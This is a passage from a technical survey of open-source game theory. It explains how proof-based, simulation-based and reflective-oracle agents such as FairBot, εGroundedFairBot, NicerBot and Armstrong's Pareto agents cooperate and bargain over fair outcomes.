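These agents search through all possible proofs, however long, which no computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a version of FairBot that checks only proofs of up to about k characters. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although it seems that each should wait for the other until it reaches the limit, and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them initially gave the right answer with a valid argument.

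Write □ₙS for the statement that S has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Critch proved that if a formal system proves

□f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

and f grows fast enough, then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The function f(k) is the length of proof that is enough to make p(k) true. It has to outgrow the overhead of reasoning about proofs, which includes the roughly log k characters needed to write down k and the extra length needed to verify one proof inside another. Critch expects verification to lengthen proofs only in proportion to their original length, in which case any f that grows faster than log k will do. For FairBot f(k) is at least k, which is ample.

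The two programs don't need the same limit on proof length, or even the same design. Critch calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. Any two fair agents cooperate if both their limits exceed some threshold and each searches for longer proofs when its opponent's program is longer. An agent whose limit is too low defects. The theorem restricts the length of the proofs but not the time needed to find them, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

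### Moving down a shared list

Barasz and colleagues left division as an open problem. Programs like FairBot and PrudentBot can turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but they don't provide a way to resolve it. A program can propose a single deal. It plays its part in the deal if it can prove that the other player will do the same, and otherwise it plays the Nash equilibrium. But if two programs each propose a different deal, both play the equilibrium. If a program instead offers a series of efficient deals, an opponent can refuse all but the one it prefers.

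Yudkowsky's principle suggests which deals to offer. An agent's fair set is the set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. In the simplest version, these are the feasible outcomes in which the other player gets no more than it would in the outcome the agent considers fair. This version omits Yudkowsky's extra penalty for skewed claims. If each agent's idea of fairness favours itself, this version gives the same result as Armstrong's rule, with each player getting what the other thinks it should get.

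For example, suppose two players get (0, 0) at the Nash equilibrium and can otherwise reach (3, 2), (2, 3), or any lottery over these three outcomes. Player 1 considers (3, 2) fair, so it accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 2. Player 2 considers (2, 3) fair, so it accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 2. The best outcome that both accept is (2, 2), although an even lottery between the two efficient deals would give each player 2.5 on average.

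To reach (2, 2), the agents need to look for agreement on it at the same time. Benja Fallenstein suggested giving them a shared list of candidate outcomes, such as (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2). At stage N, each agent skips the Nth outcome if that outcome is outside its fair set, and otherwise searches PA+N for a proof that the other will agree to it. At stage 1, agent 1 fails to find agreement on (3, 2) because agent 2 skips it. At stage 2, agent 2 fails to find agreement on (2, 3) because agent 1 skips it. At stage 3, both look for agreement on (2, 2). Each will agree if it can prove that the other will, so by Löb's theorem both searches succeed.

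Each stage needs a stronger theory because an agent reaches stage 3 only if its earlier searches have failed. To prove that agent 1 will agree to (2, 2), agent 2 must therefore also prove that agent 1 didn't stop earlier. PA+2 can't prove that a search in PA+2 fails, because that would prove its own consistency, but PA+3 includes the consistency of PA+2 as an axiom.

The list must order outcomes by their distance from the Nash equilibrium, farthest first, where distance is the total number of steps up both players' payoff scales. In the example, each player's possible payoffs are 0, 2 and 3, so (3, 2) is three steps from the equilibrium and (2, 2) is two. This order guarantees that the agents reach the best outcome in both fair sets before any worse one. The method also works with more than two players. If each agent requires that no other player get more than that player would get at the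 agent's own fair outcome, each player gets the smallest payoff that any of the others considers fair for it, provided that combination of payoffs is feasible.

### Who chooses the order?

Two agents can fail to agree even when they accept the same outcomes. Suppose both accept outcomes a and b, but agent 1 considers a first and agent 2 considers b first. Agent 1 looks in PA+1 for a proof that agent 2 will choose a. Agent 2 would choose a only after its own PA+1 search for agreement on b had failed, and PA+1 can't prove that this search fails. For the same reason, agent 2 can't prove that agent 1 will choose b. Moving to PA+2 doesn't help, because each agent then considers the outcome that the other has already passed, so both fall back on the Nash equilibrium.

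In the example with (3, 2) and (2, 3), neither agent gains by changing the order of the two outcomes, because only one agent accepts each of them. The order matters when both agents are generous. Suppose they are dividing 100 dollars, and each considers it fair to keep 40 and give the other 60. Both then accept any split that gives agent 1 between 40 and 60 dollars, so the outcome depends on which of these splits comes first in the list. Agent 1 does better if the list starts with (60, 40), and agent 2 does better if it starts with (40, 60). If each uses the list it prefers, they may fail to agree on any split.

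Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent should accept only its fair outcome and outcomes that give neither player more than the fair outcome does. The agents then have a single best outcome in common, so neither gains by changing the order. But generous agents waste everything in the region where their original fair sets overlap. In the 100-dollar example, each player gets 40 dollars and 20 are lost. If each agent offered the other the whole sum, neither would get anything.

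A commenter suggested treating such an agreement as the start of another round, in which the agents consider only outcomes that both find at least as good as the agreement. This would recover the waste, but it would also remove the penalty for self-serving ideas of fairness, because the agents would then divide whatever the penalty had destroyed. There was also no obvious way to build the extra rounds into modal agents.

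Another suggestion was to have each agent draw possible orders at random and try them in turn, using a stronger theory each time. If the agents draw from overlapping sets of orders, the probability that they find no match falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A critic asked why the agents shouldn't choose a random order together. To do that, they would need a shared source of randomness and a shared rule for turning the random numbers into an order.

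### Bargaining over products

In a later proposal, each agent demands a utility for itself, x for agent 1 and y for agent 2, and both get 0 if the demands aren't jointly feasible. The agents share a decreasing list of m values for the product xy, ending in 0, instead of an ordered list of outcomes. The Nash bargaining solution maximises xy, so the order of the list doesn't depend on the units of either agent's utility.

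For each product on the list, an agent finds the outcome on the boundary of its fair set that has this product. It starts from the largest product for which this outcome is feasible, and treats its own utility there as its basic demand. The search then has two phases:

- In the speculative phase, the agent considers m times its basic demand, then m/2 times, m/3 times, and so on down to the basic demand itself. This lets generous agents claim more than they thought they were due.
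- In the bargaining phase, it moves down the list of products and considers the demand that corresponds to each one.

At each stage, the agent tries to prove that the other's demand is no more than the agent considers fair, and that the two demands are jointly feasible. If it finds a proof, it makes the demand it is considering. Otherwise it moves to the next stage, where it uses a stronger theory.

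In the example with (3, 2) and (2, 3), let the list of products be 6, 4, 0, so m = 3. Agent 1's corresponding outcomes are (3, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0), and its basic demand is 3. Its search goes as follows:

| Theory | Demand considered | What agent 1 tries to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | y ≤ 2 and (9, y) is feasible | fails, because 9 is never feasible |
| PA+2 | 3/2 × 3 = 4.5 | y ≤ 2 and (4.5, y) is feasible | fails, because 4.5 is never feasible |
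| PA+3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | y ≤ 2 and (3, y) is feasible, so y = 2 | fails, because agent 2 is also considering 3 |
| PA+4 | 3 | the same | fails for the same reason |
| PA+5 | 2 | y ≤ 2 and (2, y) is feasible | succeeds |

Agent 2 searches in the same way, with the roles swapped. At PA+5, each agent will demand 2 if it can prove that the other's demand is fair and feasible, and a demand of 2 is both. By Löb's theorem, both agents find their proofs, so the outcome is (2, 2).

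The agents don't agree at PA+2, because the demand at that stage is 3/2 × 3 = 4.5, which isn't feasible. One commenter forgot to multiply by the basic demand of 3 and took the demand to be 3/2. Both proofs would then succeed, and the outcome would be (3/2, 3/2), which is worse for both players than (2, 2). The commenter accepted the correction from the scheme's author and came to support the proposal.

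A list with large gaps between products can still waste utility. If the products were 6, 3, 0, agent 1 would move from (3, 2) to (1.5, 2) and agent 2 from (2, 3) to (2, 1.5). Each would then demand 1.5, and they would miss (2, 2). A list with smaller gaps brings them closer to the best outcome that lies in both fair sets.

The speculative phase also solves the problem of generous agents. In the 100-dollar example, each agent has a basic demand of 40 dollars. With a list of ten products starting at 40 × 60 = 2,400, they consider demanding 10/7 × 40, or about 57 dollars, at PA+7. This fails because two demands of 57 exceed 100. At PA+8 they consider demanding 10/8 × 40 = 50, and both searches succeed. Each agent gets 50 dollars, compared with 40 under Taylor's proposal.

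The agents still need some common information. If the products are evenly spaced, the largest product and the number of entries are enough. One participant suggested that the agents might as well exchange their entire fair sets beforehand and calculate the best outcome in both sets. Another objected that this could require infinite information, whereas agents might independently settle on a natural ordering or list of products because it stands out.

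Another proposal uses random draws instead of a shared list. Each agent repeatedly draws outcomes from its fair set, heavily favouring those with high utility for itself. At stage i, it uses PA+i to look for a proof that if it plays its part in the ith outcome it drew, the other agent will play its part too. The agents are most likely to draw the same outcome at the same stage if it gives both high utility, so with enough draws they will probably agree on an outcome close to the best one in both fair sets. The construction also needs a technical condition that links each outcome to a distinct stage of the search.

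### Efficiency in other games

Even if two agents can reach an efficient deal, the players who submitted them might do better by submitting different programs. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* examines this problem for games in which each player submits a modal agent. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can change strategies together, while the others keep theirs, in a way that benefits some of its members and harms none. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, but the version played through modal agents does, for example when one player submits FairBot and the other submits PrudentBot.

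Other games may have no stable division. Suppose three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if two of them propose it. Whatever the pirates plan to do, some pair can gain by agreeing to take the third pirate's share. This is still true if the pirates are modal agents, even if they can randomise.

When players submit modal agents to play Matching Pennies, the game loses even its ordinary Nash equilibrium. The players may choose their agents at random, but each agent's move is deterministic, and for any finite set of agents there is another that beats them all. Either player can therefore respond to the other's strategy with an agent that wins almost every time. Allowing agents to randomise their moves restores the equilibrium in which both show heads half the time.

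A weaker requirement is that some Nash equilibrium be Pareto optimal. The post proves part of this for every finite game in which agents may randomise (and, for technical reasons, payoffs are algebraic numbers). If a Nash equilibrium isn't efficient, some Pareto optimum improves on it. Each player submits an agent that plays its part in that optimum if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the original equilibrium. Löb's theorem ensures that all the agents find their proofs. If a player submits an agent that behaves differently, the other agents play the original equilibrium, so that player gains nothing. This result doesn't determine the division, because the proof works for any Pareto optimum that improves on the original equilibrium.

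It also guarantees efficiency only among outcomes that the players can reach without choosing their agents at random. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two PrudentBots cooperate and get 2 each. If each player cooperated independently with probability 4/7, both would average about 3.29. The best equal outcome is an average of 5 each, which requires exactly one player to defect, chosen with equal probability.

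Modal agents can randomly decide who gets the 10 without a shared coin. Player 1 chooses at random between agents X1 and X2, and player 2 between Y1 and Y2. The agents are built so that player 1 gets the 10 if the numbers match and player 2 gets it if they don't. More generally, the post proves that players who choose their modal agents independently can reproduce any joint probability distribution over actions.

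This simple version isn't an equilibrium, since player 2 could submit DefectBot and exploit both X1 and X2. To make it stable, the post uses an infinite series of agents that also check how their opponent fares against earlier agents in the series, and defect if that opponent would exploit agents it is supposed to lose to. The players choose more complex agents with steadily decreasing probability. Both expect a payoff of 5, and neither can gain by switching.

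The infinite series is unavoidable. An agent's rank measures how many layers of simpler agents its tests involve, as when PrudentBot tests its opponent against DefectBot. The post proves that this game has no Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium if rank has any upper limit, even when agents can randomise their moves. It leaves open whether every game has such an equilibrium when rank is unlimited. A commenter thought that limitations like these were already leading researchers to replace modal combat with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

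## How do agents that simulate or query each other agree?

A program can find out what another program will do by running it instead of proving it. This also works on opponents too complicated to prove things about, such as large neural networks, which is one reason Cooper and colleagues prefer it. But two programs that begin by running each other never finish. One remedy is for each program to sometimes act without running the other. Another is to use a reflective oracle, which predicts what programs do without running them.

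### Acting without looking

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) introduced εGroundedFairBot, a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's action.

When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each program has a probability ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain contains at least k simulations is (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, and the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1, the average is 9. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate.

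To see whether a player could gain by submitting something else, take the running Prisoner's Dilemma, where U1 = 2q − p. Suppose player 1's program cooperates with εGroundedFairBot with probability p. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, so

U1 = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below ½, player 1's expected payoff rises with p, so player 1 does best by always cooperating, which yields 1, while always defecting yields 2ε. The largest ε that leaves player 1 no incentive to defect depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 4. The expected payoff from always defecting is then 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε, which does not exceed the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 2/3.

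εGroundedFairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. *Robust program equilibrium* extends the idea to other two-player games. Any strategy for a repeated game that reacts only to the opponent's last move can be turned into a program that plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and reacts to the result. The resulting program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy. For example, a constant defector exploits tit for tat only in the first round, and exploits εGroundedFairBot only when it cooperates without running a simulation.

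A smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. In an AXRP interview, Oesterheld agreed that the programs spend most of this time simulating each other without producing any useful information. A clever compiler could recognise this and draw the length of the chain of simulations at random instead of running it.

A program that takes a long time to simulate may miss out on cooperation if its opponent has a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the result, or defects if there isn't one. It may defect against εGroundedFairBot because the simulation takes too long. Any program with limited resources could fail to recognise a cooperative opponent in this way, whatever method it uses. One commenter suggested giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it could pass on to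 the programs it runs.

### Meeting other kinds of program

Programs that rely on simulation can cooperate with programs that rely on proof. Let G be the statement that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot. Oesterheld's proof takes three steps:

1. If G has a proof, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates without looking or copies FairBot.
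3. PA can therefore prove □G → G, so by Löb's theorem it proves G, and both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore modified PrudentBot to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The modified PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, the modified PrudentBot defects.

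Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get more by defecting. Oesterheld told AXRP that this isn't obviously a mistake. A player might choose at random from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. In a tournament, though, most programs that always cooperate are probably badly designed, and it's better to defect against them.

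It is also hard to learn how an opponent behaves by testing it on a simple program. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. An exploiter can beat this program by checking whether the program it faces ever inspects its opponent. The exploiter cooperates with CooperateBot, which never does, and so passes the test, but it defects against the program that ran the test.

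### Three or more players

With more than two players, simulations can multiply faster than they end. If each program simulates n opponents with probability 1 − ε, each call makes n(1 − ε) further calls on average. For n = 2 and ε = 0.1, the average is 1.8 calls at the first level, 3.24 at the second and 5.83 at the third. Cooper and colleagues showed that the probability of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or 1 in 9.

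Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose three players each choose between giving all three players 1 (cooperating) and keeping 2 for themselves (defecting). Each player cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, and otherwise simulates a random opponent and copies its action. If one player switches to defecting with probability r, each of the others defects with probability r(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The player who switched gains r from its own defection but loses 2r(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from the others' defections, so switching doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/3.

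This fails when players have to punish the specific player who defected. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3 and keeping 8, while player 1 can only take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether to punish player 2 or player 3, because player 2 may have simulated player 3, seen it defect, and defected in response.

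Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program starts with an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts the numbers, T, that come before the first one below ε. If T = 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on copies of the list with the first entry removed, then the first two, and so on up to the first T. Programs of the same kind get a smaller count on each shortened list, so no chain of simulations is longer than T.

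The results form a history of T rounds, as if the players had met repeatedly. A program can respond to the whole history, including who defected first. It can also use strategies that the earlier method rules out, such as never cooperating again after a single defection. To run in a reasonable time, the programs need to store and reuse the result of each simulation. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite when ε is small, even though the programs finish with probability 1.

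If the players share one list of random numbers, programs of this type can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, and some that they can't. Cooper and colleagues proved that these programs can reach any average payoffs available through a joint lottery, as long as every player gets strictly more than the others could force it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 10, for example, the players can use the shared list to choose who defects, which gives each of them an average of 5. Modal agents needed an infinite series of programs to do this.

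### When the players have only private randomness

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to run the others on its own, so its simulations can differ from what the others actually do. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

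With a shared list, an equilibrium exists in which each pirate gets 10 gold pieces, but with private lists, pirate 1 can profit by defecting with probability ¾. It bases this decision on one number in its list that stays the same in every simulation a given pirate runs. Each of the other two pirates therefore has a ¾ chance of seeing pirate 1 defect, and otherwise sees nothing wrong. Even if each hires a lawyer whenever they see a defection, both do so only 9 times in 16, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66.

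Cooper and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition about halting, no set of programs with private randomness, however elaborate, can sustain full cooperation among the pirates if the programs use each other only by running each other. It is still an open question which outcomes such programs can sustain in general.

The problem disappears if each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The running Prisoner's Dilemma example has this form, since U1 = 2q − p, so simulation with private randomness can sustain every (p, q) that gives both players more than 0. As with Tennenholtz's programs, this includes inefficient outcomes such as (½, ½).

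Running an opponent's program more than once can also help. Suppose player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. If sent, they become 6 dollars, and player 2 either keeps everything or returns 4 and keeps 2. Player 1 could run player 2's program once and send the money if the program returns 4. But player 2 could then submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. Player 1 would send the money with probability ¾, and player 2 would average 3 dollars each time the money was sent, or 2.25 overall. If player 1 instead runs the program twice and sends the money only if it returns 4 both times, the same program earns player 2 only about 1.69 on average. Player 2 then does best by always returning 4, which earns 2 dollars.

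### What a reflective oracle must get right

A reflective oracle gives every agent access to the same predictions. An agent asks about a program M and a threshold probability p, and the oracle's answer, O(M, p), is 0 or 1. For programs that always finish and return 0 or 1, Fallenstein and colleagues impose two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.

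When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. M may flip coins and consult the oracle. The oracle's answers are independent of each other, even when the same question is repeated.

An agent can use the oracle to estimate, to any precision, the probability that a machine M returns 1. It first asks whether the probability is above ½, then asks about ¾ if the answer is yes or ¼ if it is no, and keeps halving the range. But it can never confirm that the probability is exactly ½, because the oracle may answer randomly at that threshold.

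This last restriction prevents paradoxes. Let M be the contrary program described earlier, which asks the oracle for O(M, ½) and returns the opposite. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − a.

1. If 1 − a were above ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then a = 1, and M would never return 1.
2. If 1 − a were below ½, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Then a = 0, and M would always return 1.
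3. If 1 − a = ½, the oracle may answer at random, and a = ½ meets both conditions.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question 0 or 1 with equal probability. The odds depend on the threshold. If the program asked about a probability of 0.3 instead of ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, by the same reasoning, so that the program returned 1 with probability 0.3.

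### Why such an oracle exists

Because programs can query the oracle about each other, its answers depend on one another and can't be settled one at a time. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore find all the answers at once as a fixed point. They start with two infinite lists of probabilities. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. The second gives, for each program at each stage of its computation, a guess at the probability that it eventually returns 1.

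They then define a rule that updates both lists:

- The entry for a question becomes 1 if the program's entry is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- The entry for a program becomes the entry for the same program one step later. If the next step is a coin flip or a question to the oracle, it becomes the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A program that has finished gets its actual output.

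This rule meets the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It always allows at least one update, the allowed updates form a convex set, and its graph is closed because the rule allows every value at the threshold. The theorem also holds for infinite lists of this kind, so some pair of lists is one of its own allowed updates. The oracle's answers in that pair agree with what the programs do.

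The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't give a way to compute one. Fallenstein and colleagues turn some finite sets of questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers, so any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can compute those answers.

For the full set of questions, there is a reflective oracle whose answers an ordinary program can approximate. The program's estimates converge to the correct probabilities, but nobody can tell how close any estimate is. This result was first proved in 2016 for programs that output 0 or 1, and Wyeth and colleagues extended it to programs with more than two possible outputs.

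### Best replies lead to Nash equilibria

An agent can find its best action with a single question. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions, with the other agents' programs unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

This is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries O(E, ½) and takes the action the oracle returns. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random.

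In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, and let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1 wants the coins to match, so its program E returns 1 with probability q. Player 2 wants them to differ, so its program returns 1 with probability 1 − p. If q were above ½, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would always show tails, and q would be 0. Every other case except p = q = ½ fails in the same way, so the oracle's random answers produce the players' mixed strategies.

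When every agent chooses this way, each plays a best reply to the others, so they play a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. When the running game's utilities are rescaled to between 0 and 1, cooperating yields 1/3 less than defecting, whatever the other player does. E therefore returns 1 with probability 1/3, and the oracle's output leads both players to defect. Perfect prediction doesn't help them, because each agent evaluates its actions as if the other agent's action were fixed.

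Wyeth and colleagues extended this to long games in which the players don't initially know each other's strategies, or even the game. They constructed strategies that learn from experience and become increasingly likely to be almost the best reply to the others' strategies. Here, too, the oracle gives players who are all reasoning about each other a consistent set of beliefs.

### Why there are many reflective oracles

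The two conditions often allow more than one answer. If the self-questioning program M returns O(M, ½) instead of the opposite, it returns 1 with probability a, where a is again the probability that the oracle answers 1. An oracle that always answers 1 is then correct, and so is one that always answers 0. An oracle that gives each answer with probability ½ is also correct, because a then equals the threshold.

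Games with several equilibria leave the same freedom in choosing an oracle, since each equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. Programs that never finish leave even more freedom. To cover them, Fallenstein and colleagues change the second condition so that the oracle is required to answer 0 only if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Neither condition then restricts the oracle's answers about a program that runs forever.

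An agent that uses an oracle without knowing which one it has may get a good or bad outcome by luck. But its own code affects which predictions are correct, so a suitable program can rule out bad outcomes under every oracle.

### NicerBot

Matching players, who each cooperate with the probability that the other does, can end up at any p = q. Jessica Taylor suggested a small change that makes full cooperation the only possibility. NicerBot cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, which it learns from the oracle. Two NicerBots must satisfy

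p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p − q = −(1 − ε)(p − q), so p = q. Substituting this back gives εp = ε, so p = 1. The only fixed point is (1, 1), however small ε is. A single NicerBot is also enough to bring an ordinary matching player to full cooperation.

The equations are the same as for two copies of εGroundedFairBot, which simulates its opponent where NicerBot queries an oracle. NicerBot therefore also cooperates with a constant cooperator, and cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. But the designer has to write cooperation into NicerBot's code as the action to nudge towards, which requires knowing in advance which outcome is good.

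### Locally Pareto agents

Stuart Armstrong designed an agent that looks for improvements itself. It uses a small probability ε and a much smaller margin of error δ:

1. It asks the oracle how likely it and its opponent are to take each action, to within δ.
2. It checks whether both players would certainly gain if each made one of its actions slightly more likely.
3. If so, it takes its own part in that improvement with probability ε, and otherwise acts with the predicted probabilities. If there is no such improvement, it just acts with the predicted probabilities.

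Suppose the oracle predicts that both players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate with probability 0.3, and ε is 0.01. Both would gain by cooperating more, so the agent cooperates with probability 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.307. The prediction was wrong, so a reflective oracle can't have made it. The same is true of every prediction that could be improved on, apart from some within a small margin of a Pareto optimum. The agent therefore ends up at or very near a Pareto optimum, whatever its opponent does.

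In this game the Pareto optima are the outcomes with p = 1 or q = 1. If the opponent always defects, q = 0, so the agent must cooperate with probability close to 1, and it gets about −1. Depending on the oracle, two locally Pareto agents can end up at (1, 1) or at (1, 0), where one exploits the other.

Armstrong's non-exploitable version adds a check before the search for improvements. If the predicted outcome certainly gives the agent less than the payoff it could guarantee itself (0 in this game), the agent defects. Against a constant defector, the check makes the agent defect if the oracle predicts that it will cooperate noticeably, while the search makes it cooperate slightly if the oracle predicts that it won't cooperate at all. The only consistent result is at the boundary between these cases, where the agent cooperates with probability of about δ and loses almost nothing.

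The check doesn't stop two such agents from cooperating. The players' utilities add up to p + q, which is never negative, so they can't both be below 0. So at least one agent goes on to look for improvements, and it finds one unless the outcome is already close to efficient. The possible results are the Pareto optima that give neither player less than 0.

The table shows each agent's own utility in the running game, ignoring margins of order δ:

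| Agent | Against itself | Against a constant defector | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NicerBot | 1 | −ε | 1 |
| Locally Pareto | −1 to 2 | −1 | 1 to 2 |
| Non-exploitable | 0 to 1.5 | 0 | 1 to 2 |

The last column contains ranges because every outcome against a constant cooperator is Pareto optimal. Neither of Armstrong's agents has a reason to adjust its behaviour against this opponent, so the oracle may predict any value of p.

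### Asking for too much

An agent might try to do better by raising the expected payoff below which it defects, say from 0 to 0.5. Two agents that do this can get stuck in mutual defection. If the oracle predicts mutual defection, each agent expects a payoff of 0, which is below 0.5, so both defect and the prediction comes true.

Armstrong's solution was to let the agent accept a region of outcomes that includes mutual defection and widens towards the efficient outcomes. For example, suppose an agent accepts any outcome that gives it at least half as much as the other player. Two such agents can't both reject the same outcome, so the earlier argument still applies, and they reach an efficient outcome between (0.6, 1.2) and (1.2, 0.6). NicerBot behaves like an agent of this type that insists on at least as much as the other player.

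Now suppose player 1 is greedier and insists on at least 1.5 times as much as player 2. If player 2 has the more modest rule, they still agree on an outcome between (1.125, 0.75) and (1.2, 0.6), and player 1 benefits from being greedy. But if both players are greedy, the only outcome both accept is (0, 0), so they defect almost all the time and get almost nothing. Armstrong found that each change that helped an agent against some opponents hurt it against others.

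### The stag hunt trap

An agent that looks only for small improvements can miss large ones. In the stag hunt, each of two players hunts stag or hare. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both players prefer (4, 4), but (3, 3), where both hunt hare, is also a Nash equilibrium.

Let s and t be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 hunt stag. Player 1's utility is

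U1 = 3(1 − s) + 4st.

Near s = t = 0, the term 4st is tiny, so a player who hunts stag slightly more often loses about 3 per unit of added probability. Both players can gain from a small shift towards stag only if s + t is above ¾, for example if each already hunts stag with probability above 3/8. Locally Pareto agents and the non-exploitable version can therefore stay at (3, 3).

An agent could escape by hunting stag more often even while this lowers its payoff. If two agents are both willing to raise their probability of hunting stag just past 3/8, further increases benefit both, and they go on to reach (4, 4). To get a locally Pareto opponent to hunt stag too, an agent must be willing to raise its own probability to 3/4 by itself. But against an opponent that always hunts hare, it would then average only 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, when it could have had 3 by always hunting hare.

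### Adding a shared random signal

Armstrong's globally Pareto agent uses a random signal that both players see before they act. The oracle predicts how the players' actions depend on the signal and on each other. If the predicted outcome isn't efficient among all joint lotteries, the agent picks a small set of signals with total probability ε. It plays its part in an efficient outcome on those signals and acts as predicted on all others.

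This lets two agents avoid the worse equilibrium of the stag hunt. If the prediction is (3, 3), each agent hunts stag on some signals, which makes the prediction false. If both do so on the same signals, they also average more than 3, whereas small independent shifts would make them both worse off. The only prediction that stays true is that both always hunt stag.

Armstrong concluded that the agent always reaches a globally efficient outcome, but his sketch doesn't rule out every bad prediction when the efficient outcome is a lottery. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 10, suppose the oracle predicts that each player will cooperate with probability one half whatever the signal. If each agent privately picks a random half of the signals to cooperate on, its chance of cooperating on any given signal is one half, so the prediction is correct. But both players average only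 3.25 instead of 5. To avoid this, the agents also need to agree on which player defects on which signals.

The globally Pareto agent also needs protection from exploitation. Against an opponent that always hunts hare, any prediction in which the agent doesn't always hunt stag leaves room for improvement, so the agent always hunts stag and gets 0. Armstrong noted that the agent could be given the same kind of safety check as the non-exploitable version of the local agent.

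## How do separate ideas of fairness produce one outcome?

Armstrong's most flexible agents accept a region of outcomes instead of a single deal. *Cooperative Oracles* turns this into a bargaining procedure for any finite game. The procedure formalises Yudkowsky's principle that an agent may accept less than its fair share if its opponent loses too.

The procedure takes a utility function and a fair set from each player. The utility function must be continuous, so that a small change in any player's probabilities causes only a small change in utility. The fair set contains the outcomes in which the player does not consider itself exploited. An outcome here is a list of mixed strategies, one for each player, such as a pair (p, q) in the running Prisoner's Dilemma.

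The jointly fair set, F, contains the outcomes that are in every player's fair set. The procedure picks a Pareto optimum within F, choosing arbitrarily if there are several. Better outcomes may exist outside F, but at least one player would object to each of them.

"Fair" has a narrow meaning here. A player's fair set reflects only its objections to its own treatment, and the player may be willing to exploit others. The procedure also never compares one player's utility with another's, so doubling all of player 1's utilities changes neither F nor the Pareto optima in it. A player may, however, have compared utilities when it chose its fair set.

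### Which sets qualify as fair sets

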